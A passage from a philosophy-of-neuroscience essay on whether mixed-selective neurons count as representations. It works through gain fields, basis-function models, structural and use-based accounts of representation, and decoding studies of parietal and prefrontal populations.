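| cos x cos e | 0.814 | 0.643 | 1 | 0 |
| sin x sin e | 0.171 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| sin x cos e | 0.470 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cos x sin e | 0.296 | 0.766 | 0 | 1 |

Before the eye movement, one readout receives 0.814 − 0.171 = 0.643, which is the cosine of 50 degrees. The other receives 0.470 + 0.296 = 0.766, which is the sine. Both are needed to determine the cup's direction, because the cosine alone would be the same for a cup 50 degrees to the left. The eye movement changes every unit's activity, but the two totals stay the same.

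Units that only add could not do this, because any weighted sum of them has an interaction term d of zero. For retinal positions of 0 and 30 degrees and eye positions of 0 and 20 degrees, the value of d for cos(x + e) is

cos 50 − cos 30 − cos 20 + cos 0 = 0.643 − 0.866 − 0.940 + 1 = −0.163

Sines and cosines can be negative, which firing rates cannot. One solution is to replace each product with four units whose factors never fall below zero:

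cos x cos e = ¼ [(1 + cos x)(1 + cos e) + (1 − cos x)(1 − cos e) − (1 + cos x)(1 − cos e) − (1 − cos x)(1 + cos e)]

For the cup, this gives (3.620 + 0.008 − 0.113 − 0.260) / 4 = 0.814, as before. The negative signs are now only in the readout's weights, and inhibitory connections can supply those.

### Basis functions and their cost

Basis functions are a set of fixed functions whose weighted sums can approximate many other functions of the same inputs. Pouget and Sejnowski proposed that parietal neurons provide such a set, and they modelled each neuron with two curves that are positive everywhere:

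h = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σ²) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(e − eᵢ) / T))

The first factor is a bell curve centred on the retinal position xᵢ, with a width σ of 18 degrees. The second is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and reaches one half when the eyes are at eᵢ. T, which is 8 degrees, sets how gradually it rises.

For a unit with xᵢ and eᵢ both at zero and a target at x = 18, the first factor is 0.607. With the eyes 8 degrees to the right, the second factor is 0.731 and the unit's activity is 0.443. With the eyes 8 degrees to the left and the target on the same part of the retina, the second factor is 0.269 and the activity falls to 0.163.

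The simulation used 11 retinal centres and 11 eye-position centres, with one unit for each of the 121 pairs. Two readouts received input from all the units. One was trained to produce a bell-shaped response to a position relative to the head, as an area that guides reaching might need, and the other a bell-shaped response to a position on the retina, as an area that controls saccades might need. After training on 441 combinations of retinal and eye position, both readouts were within 3 per cent of the correct values on average. The readouts differed only in their weights, and Pouget and Sejnowski stress that the retinal readout had to learn its weights just as the other did, so neither frame of reference had a special status in the population.

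This versatility requires many neurons, because the model needs a unit for every combination of curves. Separate populations for retinal and eye position would need 11 + 11 = 22 units, but the combined one needs 11 × 11 = 121. If each variable has a horizontal and a vertical component, the number rises to 11⁴, or 14,641. Adding two angles for the position of the head brings it to 11⁶, or nearly 1.8 million. The brain therefore probably could not combine many variables this finely in a single population.

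The gain also has to be a curved function of eye position, e. If every unit's gain were a straight line in e, any weighted sum of the units at a fixed retinal position would be one too. It could not produce a bell-shaped response to head-centred position, which rises and then falls as the eyes move. This looks like a problem for the model, because about 40 per cent of recorded gain fields were planar (the equivalent of a straight line for two-dimensional eye position) and another 40 per cent had a planar component.

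Pouget and Sejnowski reply that a sigmoid measured at only nine eye positions can easily look like a plane. They fitted planes to the gain fields of 174 cells from area 7a and extended the planes beyond the measured positions. Many cells would have fallen silent within 40 degrees of straight ahead, which is within the normal range of eye movements. A response that decreases steadily and then stops at zero is already nonlinear, and simulated units of this kind worked as well as the sigmoid ones. The estimate of where cells fall silent assumes that their responses would have stayed linear at untested eye positions.

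### Rival descriptions of a single unit

Suppose the unit in the example above is firing at 0.443. The target might be 18 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze with the eyes 8 degrees to the right, or at the centre of gaze with the eyes about 2 degrees to the left. Relative to the head, the target would be 26 degrees to the right in the first case and about 2 degrees to the left in the second. The unit's firing rate therefore does not determine the target's retinal position, its head-centred position or the position of the eyes. Neuroscientists could nevertheless describe the unit as representing any of them.

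The unit could be said to represent retinal position because its receptive field stays in the same place on the retina. A readout would then have to remove the effect of eye position. But the unit could also be said to represent eye position, because its gain varies with where the eyes point. In *Recovering stimulus locations using populations of eye-position modulated neurons*, Sereno, Sereno and Lehky (2014) recorded visual responses while monkeys looked at the same target from different gaze angles, and recovered the eye positions from populations of LIP neurons. They also recovered eye positions, less accurately, from the anterior inferotemporal cortex, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects. Eye position can therefore be recoverable from an area whose main function is probably not to locate targets for the hand.

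The pair (x, e) fits the unit's responses best. The full combination of variables does so for any unit, but it is a more informative description here because researchers had a reason to name it before they looked at the responses.

A unit might also represent part of the target's head-centred position. In what Pouget and Sejnowski call a vectorial code, each neuron's rate is proportional to how far the target lies from the head along that neuron's preferred direction. Such a neuron would have linear mixed selectivity for x and e but pure selectivity for a. Its receptive field would have to slope across the whole visual field, and its preferred direction would have to be the same for retinal position and eye position. The recorded receptive fields were bell-shaped and averaged about 44 degrees across. The two preferred directions could be compared in only two cells from published data, and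 in both cells they were opposite.

Some parietal neurons partly fit the description. *Motor-Related Signals in the Intraparietal Cortex Encode Locations* reports earlier recordings in which neurons' response fields ranged from mostly eye-centred to mostly head-centred, with most in between. The analysis covered the locations of the response fields but not changes in their gain, so it does not show that a cell with a fixed retinal field and a variable gain represents a head-centred position.

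Ramsey could say that the unit represents nothing, because it only multiplies two quantities and passes on the product, and the model's success depends on nothing more. Pouget and Sejnowski's account of the readouts gives him some support. On their account, each behaviour can use only the frame of reference that its readout extracts. The saccade readout extracts a retinal position, and the reaching readout extracts a head-centred one. Both use this unit's activity only as one term in a weighted sum.

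The total sent to the reaching system is a better candidate for a representation. It corresponds to the position of what the animal is trying to touch, and if it is wrong, the hand will miss. The total comes closer than the single unit to meeting Rupert's condition about guiding behaviour, since no behaviour is directed at "18 degrees right on the retina with the eyes 8 degrees right".

### Whether the signal is ready in time

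A gain field can help an animal locate a target only if it reflects the current eye position. Xu, Karachi and Goldberg (2012) tested this by measuring how LIP neurons responded to targets that flashed briefly after a saccade. The gain fields were unreliable for at least 150 milliseconds after the saccade. Most cells with a steady gain field still had the gain for the old eye position. *The Need for Speed* (2012), a commentary in the same issue of *Neuron*, concluded that gain fields update too slowly to help compute the targets of upcoming saccades.

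Other recordings seemed to contradict this. Morris and colleagues (2012) had monkeys make 10-degree saccades to the right or downwards from five starting positions. They compared firing between 700 and 300 milliseconds before the saccade with firing between 300 and 700 milliseconds after it began, then subtracted the activity of cells whose firing decreased from that of cells whose firing increased. The resulting signal began to change before the eyes moved but lagged behind them during the movement. In *Eye-position signals in the dorsal visual system are accurate and precise* (2013), Morris, Bremmer and Krekelberg reported good eye-position signals on short timescales from four visual areas. In *The Dorsal Visual System Predicts Future and Remembers Past Eye Position* (2016), the same three researchers applied linear decoders to parietal recordings and could recover future, past and current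 eye positions.

Graf and Andersen (2014), in *Inferring eye position from populations of lateral intraparietal neurons*, replied directly to Xu and colleagues. They recorded 343 LIP neurons in two monkeys, in 51 groups of simultaneously recorded cells. Each monkey looked at one of nine points on a grid while a target flashed for 300 milliseconds at one of the eight neighbouring points. After a delay of about 1.3 seconds, the monkey made a saccade in darkness to the remembered location. A decoder could estimate the starting eye position, the saccade direction and the final eye position from the neurons' spike counts before, during and after the saccade. A selected set of 20 neurons did nearly as well as much larger populations.

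Graf and Andersen concluded that gain fields update almost instantly, which seems to go further than their measurements. Their decoder could anticipate where the eyes would land because it combined signals for the starting position and the saccade's direction. The monkeys also saw nothing for the first half-second after the saccade, whereas Xu and colleagues measured responses to flashes in that period. A population can contain enough information to work out the new eye position while the gain of its visual responses is still out of date. The timing may also vary between areas. *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion* reports that visual responses in the medial superior temporal area reflected the new eye position almost as soon as the eyes arrived.

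Stocks and Hamker (2025), in *Bridging Conflicting Views on Eye Position Signals*, built a model of LIP that reproduces the main findings of both sides. It has two 40 × 40 maps of gain-field neurons. One map receives a signal from sensors in the eye muscles, delayed by 120 to 250 milliseconds. The other receives a corollary discharge, an internal copy of the command to move the eyes, which starts to build up 50 milliseconds before the saccade. Neurons in the first map update late, like those that Xu and colleagues recorded, but a linear decoder that uses both maps can follow the eyes accurately through the movement. This decoder recovered past eye positions less well than the one Morris and colleagues used on real neurons.

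Stocks and Hamker warn against concluding that the brain reads out eye position in this way. Their decoder needs a new set of weights for each different saccade, and it learns them from a correct record of eye position, which the brain may not have. The dispute has therefore produced better evidence about what information parietal populations contain than about what the rest of the brain reads out from them.

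The slow gain fields are also a possible case of misrepresentation. If they represent current eye position, they are wrong for at least 150 milliseconds after a saccade. But Xu and colleagues suggested that they might recalibrate the corollary discharge after a movement. A record of the old eye position could be useful for that, so the same activity need not be an error. Whether the activity is an error depends on how later processes use it, which the recordings do not establish.

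People do make errors of about the right kind. In total darkness, they tend to misplace a flash in the direction of the saccade if it comes just before the eyes move, and in the opposite direction if it comes during the movement. The classical explanation is that the brain combines the flash's retinal position with a sluggish eye-position signal. If so, an inaccurate internal state leads to an inaccurate judgement of where the flash was, as one would expect of a representation. Ramsey could still describe the eye-position signal as a slow link in a causal chain.

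It is also uncertain whether gain fields in LIP cause these errors. Graf and Andersen found no loss of accuracy in LIP around the time of the saccade and suggested that the errors arise in another area. *A circuit model for transsaccadic space updating and mislocalization* (Wang, Tsien and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same errors with a model in which receptive fields in LIP and the frontal eye fields shift around the time of a saccade.

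### What Grush and Shagrir conclude

Two philosophers have examined the Zipser and Andersen model in detail. In a 2001 chapter, Grush asked what distinguishes a system that computes from one whose behaviour a computer could merely calculate. The solar system, for example, follows Newton's laws without computing where the planets will go next.

*On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge*, a reply to the chapter, sets out his answer. Grush distinguished two ways of giving meaning to neural activity. In "a-semantics", the activity corresponds to the steps of an algorithm. In "e-semantics", it corresponds to things in the environment, and the brain uses it to stand in for them. A neuron in area 7a has a-semantics if its firing rate is the product of the right two numbers. It has e-semantics only if those numbers stand for the position of an image on the retina and the angle of the eyes.

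Grush thought that computational neuroscience needed e-semantics and mostly provided only a-semantics. He also thought that carrying information was not enough for representation. NeuWrite West recounts his example of pressure-sensitive cells in an animal's feet, which fire more when the animal has eaten a lot, although nobody would say that their function is to signal how much it has eaten. He concluded that neuroscience relies on a notion of representation that it has not supplied.

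*On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge* objects that e-semantics looks for the content of every representation in the physical environment, but brown things, for instance, may share no physical property except their effect on creatures with colour vision. This objection has little force against gain fields, because the angle between a cup and a person's head exists whether or not any brain measures it.

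Shagrir is more optimistic about what the model explains. He argues that scientists treat a system as a computer when they want to explain how it performs a semantic task, meaning a task they define by what its inputs and outputs represent. The explanation works because mathematical relations among the neural signals match those among the things represented. In area 7a, the term r − r₀ in the formula for a cell's activity corresponds roughly to the distance between the target's image and the centre of the cell's receptive field. If the geometry of eyes and heads were different, the same formula could describe the same activity without explaining how a brain locates a target.

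Shagrir also discusses an imaginary cell that is close to the AND unit. It receives one input for brown things and another for cows. Its output is above 50 millivolts if both inputs are above 50, below 25 if both are below 25, and between 25 and 50 otherwise. The cell computes AND if everything above 50 counts as "on", and OR if everything above 25 does. He says that content determines which description is relevant, and because the cell's task is to detect brown cows, that description is AND.

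Given the assumption that the inputs represent brown things and cows, this argument explains why the output represents brown cows. It does not explain why the inputs represent anything, and Shagrir does not claim that it does. He says that researchers assign the semantic task before the computational explanation begins, and that talk of representation in computational neuroscience may refer to little more than causal relations between stimuli and responses. He also thinks that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective.

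A car's differential shows why the assumption matters. Its main gear turns at the average speed of the two driven wheels, so its rotation corresponds to the average distance they have covered. An engineer could use the gear as a distance meter and explain its accuracy just as Shagrir explains area 7a, but in an ordinary car the gear only transmits power.

### Tiling and random wiring

In the basis-function model, as in random expansion, only the readouts have to learn the task. Pouget and Sejnowski point out that the choice of basis functions does not depend on what the readouts will compute, so the brain could form them largely without feedback about its errors. The functions do not need a tidy shape either, since many other curves worked in their simulations.

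Lehky, Sereno and Sereno (2016), in *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space*, also recovered eye positions from model neurons with planar, sigmoidal, elliptical and hyperbolic gain fields. This is an easier test than producing a bell-shaped response to head-centred position, which planar gain fields could not do.

Pouget and Sejnowski's population is distinctive because its units tile the space of inputs. Their centres are evenly spaced along both variables, so every combination of target and gaze within the range activates some units, and neighbouring units respond to similar combinations. A readout that has learned where to reach for some combinations will therefore be nearly right for those in between. Random connections may cover the space unevenly unless there are very many units.

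Tiling also lets someone who knows the centres of 120 of the 121 units predict what the last one responds to without recording from it. This removes the worry that researchers have chosen the conjunction to fit the responses. By contrast, knowing the inputs to all the other Kenyon cells in a fly's mushroom body would reveal little about the inputs to one that samples at random. The even grid is an idealisation, however, because real gain fields vary in shape, and in the 174 cells from area 7a the estimated eye positions at which the cells would fall silent were unevenly distributed.

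The substitution argument is weaker here than for the network that learned XOR, where any unit with an interaction would do. Moving a gain-field unit elsewhere on the grid leaves a gap in the coverage. The gap may not matter much, because the retinal tuning curves are wide compared with the 12 degrees between their centres, so a retrained readout could make up for much of the loss. Predictability is also not enough for representation. An organ builder can work out the length of a missing pipe from the pipes on either side, but the pipe does not represent the key that makes it sound.

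## Structural accounts and the geometry of population activity

A map can guide a walker because distances between points on the paper correspond to distances between places on the ground. Philosophers call a state that works this way a structural representation, and many, including Ramsey, think it meets the job description challenge. A population of mixed-selective units could be a structural representation if the relations among its activity patterns mirrored relations among conditions in the world and the animal relied on those relations to act.

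### What a map does

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski set out four conditions for structural representation. In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), Facchin calls this the most demanding account available, but he thinks it fails.

| Condition | What it requires | A street map |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | Parts of the vehicle correspond one to one to parts of the target, and relations among them correspond too | Points correspond to landmarks, and distances on paper to distances on the ground |
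| Action guidance | The system relies on this similarity when it acts on the target | A visitor compares distances to find the shortest route |
| Decouplability | The vehicle can guide action while the target is not affecting it | The visitor plans the route at home |
| Error detection | The system can discover that the vehicle is inaccurate | The visitor keeps getting lost and stops trusting the map |

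The similarity condition has a more exact form. Let A and B be two parts of the vehicle, and let a and b be the corresponding parts of the target. There must be one relation R in the vehicle and one relation G in the target such that

R(A, B) → G(a, b)

Whenever R holds between two parts of the vehicle, G holds between the corresponding parts of the target. On a map, R might be "to the left of" and G "to the west of".

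Similarity alone cannot make a map represent a town, because the town resembles the map just as much, and the map resembles itself even more closely. Action guidance deals with both problems, because a visitor uses the map to get around the town, not the other way around.

The structural account meets Ramsey's demands more directly than the receptor notion does. It gives the vehicle a job that familiar representations do, and content matters to how the vehicle does it. If a map shows a bridge north of a station, the spatial relation between their marks on the paper determines both what the map shows and where a visitor following it goes.

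### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that similarity between a vehicle and its target literally causes success. They use James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed X and no other variable would change Y. Here X is the degree of similarity, and Y is how well the system performs.

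Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat's hippocampus, where "place cells" fire when the animal is in particular locations. Cells for nearby locations tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles the layout of the surroundings. They imagine an experimenter who distorts this pattern while the rat is in a familiar maze. If the rat relies on the similarity, it should get worse at finding food, and a larger distortion should make it worse still.

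Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the similarity between the rat's brain and the maze helps explain the rat's success, against the objection that the brain's structure must be the cause because the experimenter changed nothing else. They reply that the brain's structure determines what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. If the experimenter rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted pattern, the same movements would lead to food again. Across mazes, success therefore correlates with a good match between pattern and maze, not with any particular pattern of joint activity. They add that a closer match helps only up to a point, because an overly detailed map takes a lot of resources to build and use.

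This is a convincing argument that a relation can be a cause, but not that the relation is representational. A key's match with its lock is also causally relevant to whether it opens the lock, even though the key doesn't represent anything.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can exclude the key because they also require control from within the system. They compare two people crossing a city. One knows the way by heart and responds to landmarks, turning left at the church, for example. The other follows a satellite navigation system, so what happens inside the device determines where she turns. While the rat is asleep or planning, its place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes. The rat may be using these sequences to compare routes before it moves, and nothing like this happens in a key.

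### Distances between activity patterns

Place cells have an obvious target because locations stand in spatial relations to one another. For a population that responds to the task variables x and y, the corresponding relations are similarities between task conditions. For example, the condition (0, 0) differs from (1, 0) in one variable and from (1, 1) in two. The question is whether the activity patterns preserve these relations.

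The distance between two patterns is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their firing rates. Suppose one population has two pure units, one for x and one for y, and another has four units that each respond to a single combination of x and y.

| Condition (x, y) | Two pure units | Four conjunctive units |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
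| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The pure units' patterns form a square. Conditions that differ in one variable are 1 apart, and conditions that differ in both are √2 apart. In the conjunctive population, any two patterns differ in two units, so every distance is √2. The distances therefore show only whether two conditions are the same or different, not how many variables they differ in.

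This affects what a readout can do in conditions it was not trained on. Suppose a decoder learns to report x while y is 0. It puts its boundary halfway between the two training patterns and gives no weight to any unit that did not vary between them. With the pure units, it gives the x unit a weight of 1 and reports x = 1 when the weighted sum is above 0.5. When y changes to 1, the sums are still 0 and 1, so the decoder still reports x correctly.

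With the conjunctive units, the decoder learns a weight of −1 for the (0, 0) unit and 1 for the (1, 0) unit, with a boundary at 0. When y is 1, both units are silent, so the weighted sum is 0 whatever x is, and the decoder performs at chance, which is 50%.

From the same training, the decoder could also have learned to report whether x and y differ, because when y is 0 they differ exactly when x is 1. Only the test at y = 1 shows which rule the decoder learned, and which one it learns depends on the geometry of the population activity.

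| Population | Distances between patterns | Correct about x at y = 1 | Correct about whether x and y differ at y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pure units | 1 or 1.41 | 100% | 0% |
| Four conjunctive units | 1.41 | 50% | 50% |
| One XOR unit | 0 or 1 | 0% | 100% |
| x, y and an AND unit | 1, 1.41 or 1.73 | 100% | 0% |

Mixed selectivity does not by itself prevent this kind of transfer. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes both units mixed without changing any distances, so a decoder for x transfers as well as before. The population in the last row includes an AND unit and still transfers perfectly. The AND unit also allows a readout trained on all four conditions to sort them in every possible way.

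Real brains seem to combine these advantages. In a 2020 study of neurons in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of monkeys, Silvia Bernardi and colleagues called a variable "abstract" if a decoder for it generalised to conditions left out of its training. Several variables met this standard at once, and a linear readout could still separate the conditions in many other ways.

The example also gives a test of whether a readout relies on structural similarity. Suppose an experimenter moves the pure population's pattern for condition (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (0.2, 1). Each condition still has its own pattern, so the population carries as much information as before. But the decoder trained at y = 0 now misclassifies condition (1, 1), because 0.2 is below its boundary of 0.5. A readout trained on all four conditions could avoid the mistake by putting its boundary at 0.1.

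The arrangement of the patterns therefore matters when a readout has to generalise, but if the readout has learned every case separately, the patterns only need to be distinguishable. On the structural account, whether a population represents anything depends partly on which kind of readout the animal has, and recordings of the population alone do not show that.

### How learning changes prefrontal geometry

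In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) followed these geometrical changes as two macaques learned an XOR rule from scratch. In each trial, a blue or green stimulus appeared, followed by a square or a diamond. Only blue with a square and green with a diamond led to a reward. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze still, but as they learned the rule, they increasingly broke off the trials that would bring no reward.

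The first experiment covered 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and began with the monkeys' first session on the task. Early in learning, a decoder could recover colour, shape and the combination that predicted reward. By the last of four learning stages, it had become worse at recovering colour and shape but no worse at recovering the combination. It had also become worse at recovering the width of the shapes, which never affected the reward.

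Colour, shape and width together give eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions fell with learning. The condition averages also became more concentrated along a single direction, which accounted for 47 per cent of their variance in the first stage and 58 per cent in the last.

The individual neurons changed in a similar way. At first, their selectivity for colour, shape and the combination of the two was statistically indistinguishable from random mixing. By the end, it had moved significantly towards a "minimal" model in which neurons respond only to the combination.

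These units might seem to become representations through learning, since they start with arbitrary responses and end with responses to something the animal cares about, which is the sort of change Dretske's account requires. The structural account does not support this conclusion, because a population that fitted the minimal model exactly would have only two patterns, one for reward and one for no reward, with a single distance between them. It would have less internal structure than the square and would be harder to distinguish from a simple receptor. Wójcik and colleagues also acknowledge that activity related to the combination could reflect expecting a reward or preparing a movement.

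Their second experiment is more favourable to the structural account. It introduced two new colours, pink and khaki, each with the same shape rule as one of the old colours. The main analysis covered activity after the colour appeared but before the shape did, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

Early and late in learning, a decoder was about equally accurate at identifying which of the two rules applied. However, a decoder trained on the old colours became better at identifying the rule for the new ones, and vice versa. Neurons' preferences between the rules also became more consistent across the two sets of colours, with the correlation rising from −0.15 in the first stage (not significantly different from zero) to 0.37 in the last.

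The amount of decodable information about the rule thus stayed roughly the same, but its arrangement changed. An account based only on covariation would not capture this change. The new arrangement put colours with the same consequences on the same side of a shared boundary, which would help the brain apply what it had learned about one colour to another.

There is less evidence that the monkeys relied on this arrangement. They avoided unrewarded trials more successfully in their first three sessions with the new colours than in their first three on the original task, but much of the alignment between the colour sets developed after this advantage appeared. Activity related to the reward-predicting combination generalised from the start, so it fits the timing better, but it might only reflect expected reward. Nobody altered the geometry to see whether behaviour changed with it. The experiment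 also did not test decouplability, because Wójcik and colleagues analysed responses to stimuli the monkeys had just seen.

The experiment also cannot show that any particular neuron changed its role, because the electrodes moved between sessions and sampled new neurons each time. If units do become representations through learning, they most plausibly do so by joining a population whose arrangement a readout uses. A unit could acquire such a role without becoming sensitive to anything new.

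### Whether receptors meet the same conditions

The structural account answers Ramsey's challenge only if receptors fail the account's conditions, but Facchin argues that some receptors meet all four. His main example is the thermostat's metal strip, which bends as the room gets warmer. Each shape of the strip corresponds to a temperature, and the shapes are in the same order as the temperatures, so the strip is structurally similar to what it tracks.

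Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that this similarity exists but deny that the thermostat relies on it. They imagine a strip whose shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. This would disrupt the similarity, but the thermostat would still work as long as each shape occurred at the right temperature and switched the furnace appropriately. Someone using a map, by contrast, relies on how its points are related.

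Facchin replies that every receptor relies on another similarity. If the room warms from 15 to 20 to 25 degrees but the strip goes through the shapes for 15, 25 and then 20, the thermostat will control the furnace badly. Its success therefore depends on whether the strip's states follow one another in the same order, and at the same intervals, as the temperatures.

The weakness of this reply is that the thermostat fails because the strip has the wrong shape for the temperature at each of the last two steps. No one could disturb the order while keeping every shape matched to the current temperature. Facchin himself says that the similarity holds only because the strip indicates temperature, so it is hard to see what the similarity contributes. By contrast, moving one corner of the square of activity patterns ruins the decoder's generalisation even though every pattern stays reliably tied to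 its condition, so in that case the arrangement matters separately from indication.

An example from Shea, which Facchin discusses, illustrates a similar point about behaviour. In it, vervet monkeys have three alarm calls for three predators, and taller predators happen to get higher-pitched calls. The pitches mirror the predators' heights, but the vervets respond to each call separately and don't use the relation between pitches. Much the same is true of the four conjunctive units when a readout has learned a separate weight for each.

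For the other two conditions, Facchin uses examples from robotics, including a robot that pushes a cube and a control network that behaves as if it had noticed a mismatch between expected and actual inputs. He concludes that the four conditions cannot be enough for representation, since receptors are only causal mediators. Someone more sympathetic to receptors could draw the opposite conclusion and count the sophisticated ones as representations. Facchin has also become less sure that receptors are structural representations, and in *Neural Representations Unobserved* he says he is inclined to deny it.

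Morgan had already argued in 2013 that the two notions are the same. He thinks they seem different because philosophers confuse structural representations with the mental models people use to remember or imagine things. He finds structural representations even in plants. A plant's internal clock, for example, can keep a roughly daily rhythm in constant darkness, and the stages of its cycle correspond to the stages of the day.

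The clock is a harder case for Gładziejewski and Miłkowski than the thermostat, because it does not simply react to the sun. They could deny that a plant can detect errors in its clock, although light does reset it. They could also accept the clock as a representation, since Ramsey asks what it takes to represent, not to have a mind. Morgan is willing to call such states genuine representations, but he does not think they are distinctively mental. If he is right, a structural representation in the prefrontal cortex would be genuine but would not on its own explain what is special about thought.

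Greg Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro hold that structural representations and receptors differ in degree, because both depend on a correspondence between the vehicle's states and the world. Populations do seem to vary by degree in how many distances there are between their activity patterns. Two patterns have one distance between them, and a hundred have 4,950. A readout might rely on many of these distances or only a few. On this view, there may be no exact point at which a growing population starts to represent, but a population whose geometry guides generalisation across many conditions would still be very different from a switch.

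### Whether neuroscientists have observed them

Piccinini and Thompson (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that much of this debate is out of date, because experimenters routinely observe and manipulate neural representations. They consider these representations as real as neurons. *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* adds that neuroscientists first posited representations in the nineteenth century, when they could not observe them, and have since developed techniques for measuring and altering them.

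Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, sets out Piccinini and Thompson's criteria. A sensory signal is a representation if it carries information about something outside the system, if similar signals correspond systematically to similar external states, and if the system uses the signals to guide behaviour. Their evidence includes prefrontal neurons that stay active after a stimulus has gone, and an experiment in which electrically stimulating neurons tuned to one direction of motion made monkeys more likely to move their eyes in that direction.

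The stimulation experiment shows that the activity affects behaviour and does not merely accompany it, but Ramsey already accepts that receptors have effects of this kind. Drayson makes the related objection that an electrode may allow researchers to observe a neuron's activity, but they need a theory of representation to conclude that the activity represents. She does not deny that neural representations exist, but she thinks the case for them depends on how well the theories that posit them explain the evidence.

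*Neural Representations Unobserved* goes further and argues that nothing recorded so far meets Gładziejewski's conditions. The visual and touch areas of the cortex contain what look like maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the retina or body. Facchin argues that a neuron's position does not affect what it does as long as its connections stay the same. He cites an experiment in which researchers connected infrared sensors pointing in all directions to the touch area of rats' cortex. The connections matched the layout of the body in some rats but not in others. All the rats learned to use the sensors well, although those with the natural layout learned faster.

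Facchin next argues that mixed selectivity conflicts with structural similarity, which requires each part of the vehicle to correspond to one part of the target. Most neurons respond to several things, and even place cells respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. Facchin compares such a neuron to a dot on a map that marks both Paris and Rome. A map can contain a few such dots, but he thinks it stops being a map if most of its dots are ambiguous. He also cites evidence that sites in the motor cortex that control more than one limb become more common as young animals develop better control. If performance depended on a one-to-one match, we would expect these sites to become less common.

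A defender could avoid this objection by treating patterns as the parts that correspond to conditions. When the square is rotated, both units respond to both variables, but each condition still has exactly one pattern. The patterns then need to be distinct and suitably spaced, and mixed selectivity in the units does not prevent that.

Facchin has a separate objection to this move. A population can produce only one pattern at a time, whereas all the points on a map exist together. He argues that patterns at different times cannot be parts of a single physical vehicle, and that the set of all possible patterns is an abstract object, which cannot cause anything in a brain. Ramsey and Shea define structural representation more loosely, as a collection of vehicles whose relations mirror those in a target domain. Facchin responds that this definition may answer the content question (what each pattern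 represents), but it leaves open the status question (how any of them functions as a representation).

The decoder that generalises offers at least a partial answer. Its weights persist from one pattern to the next, so what it learned from the patterns at y = 0 determines what it does with the patterns at y = 1, and whether it succeeds depends on how the two pairs are related. Relations between patterns that never occur together can therefore affect behaviour through a readout that receives all of them. This gives the geometry a causal role, though a more limited one than that of a map the animal can consult in advance. Evidence of the fuller role would have to resemble the hippocampal sequences, with a population going through patterns when the corresponding conditions are absent and the animal acting on the result.

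### What remains for a single unit

A single mixed unit has very little structure. It has one firing rate at any moment, and two rates can differ only in which is higher and by how much. The sum unit's rates of 0, 1 and 2 mirror how many of the two variables are 1, so its responses have a simple order. The AND unit has only two rates, which mirror only the difference between one combination of values and the rest.

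*Neural Representations Unobserved* also points out that a momentary response has no obvious parts that could correspond to parts of a target. No neuroscientist claims, for instance, that the first spike in a burst represents the left end of a line. Drayson notes that this is also a problem for Piccinini and Thompson, because they require a mapping between structures but count single neurons among their examples.

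Defenders of structural accounts usually say that single neurons are parts of larger representations, as a dot is part of a map. The dot represents a town because of its place on the map, and it would represent nothing on a blank sheet. This comparison suits a place cell better than a unit in a mixed population. If someone erases a dot, the map loses one town and the rest stay where they were. If someone removes the y unit from the square, the patterns for (0, 0) and (0, 1) become identical, and so do those for (1, 0) and (1, 1). The unit affects every condition's position because it supplies one coordinate for each.

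A mixed-selective unit may be like a letter in a written word. The letter "d" distinguishes "dog" from "log" and helps distinguish thousands of other words, but it does not represent any part of a dog. On the structural account, a unit could likewise be essential to a population that represents the animal's situation without being a representation itself.

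## Use-based accounts and how use is tested

Whether the geometry of a population matters to an animal depends on what the animal's readouts do with it. Use-based accounts start from this dependence and hold that a state represents something because of how its consumers use it. A consumer is any process that takes the state as input and acts on the result, and a readout is the simplest kind. On such an account, a mixed-selective unit could be a representation even if its responses match nothing with a name, as long as the right sort of consumer uses it in the right way.

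### Consumers and their success

Ruth Millikan developed the best-known account of this kind in the 1980s. In her account, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and both have proper functions. A proper function is an effect that explains why natural selection or learning preserved devices of that type. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the normal way. A honeybee's dance, for example, sends other bees to a source of nectar. Their flight normally succeeds only if there is nectar at a certain place, so the dance represents nectar as being there. If the nectar has gone, the dance is false, even if the bee performed it well.

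A state's content therefore need not be the condition it correlates with best. Beavers slap the water with their tails at many harmless disturbances, and other beavers dive when they hear the slap. Diving is useful only when there is danger, so the slap represents danger even if most slaps are false alarms. Covariation raised a problem for mixed units because some combination of conditions always fits a unit's responses perfectly. Considering use helps, because that combination may not be the condition the unit's consumer needs.

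For Millikan, a part's function depends on its history. Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, agrees that representing something is having the function of tracking it, but follows the philosopher Robert Cummins in defining a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. A unit could then have a function as soon as a readout began to rely on it, whatever its past, but the function would depend on which capacity researchers chose to explain.

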